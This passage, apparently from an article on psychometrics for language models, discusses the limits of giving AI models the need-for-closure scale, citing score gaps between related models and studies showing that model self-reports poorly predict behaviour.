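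The 15-item version of the need for closure scale in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, includes the statement "When I have made a decision, I feel relieved" and another about enjoying life more with a consistent routine. A model trained to deny having feelings or a daily life may disagree with both, and so get a lower closure score, however quickly it settles on its answers.

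Closely related models can also score very differently. On the shared component, GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, a gap of nearly two-thirds of the range across all 50 models. A similar gap in their need-for-closure scores would be little reason to think that one gives early evidence far more weight than the other.

Models' reports about themselves can be poor guides to their behaviour. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), models made decisions with a partner and reported how responsible they felt for the result. Their answers had little connection with how much they had compromised. Researchers also use closure questionnaires to test how well a model can imitate a particular person, as in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026). A good score there means that the model predicted that person's answers, not that it has the trait itself.

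Webster and Kruglanski could check people's scores on the scale against their behaviour in experiments. Nobody appears to have tested whether models with high closure scores rely more on early evidence, or whether those scores predict how a model behaves when its token budget is tight.
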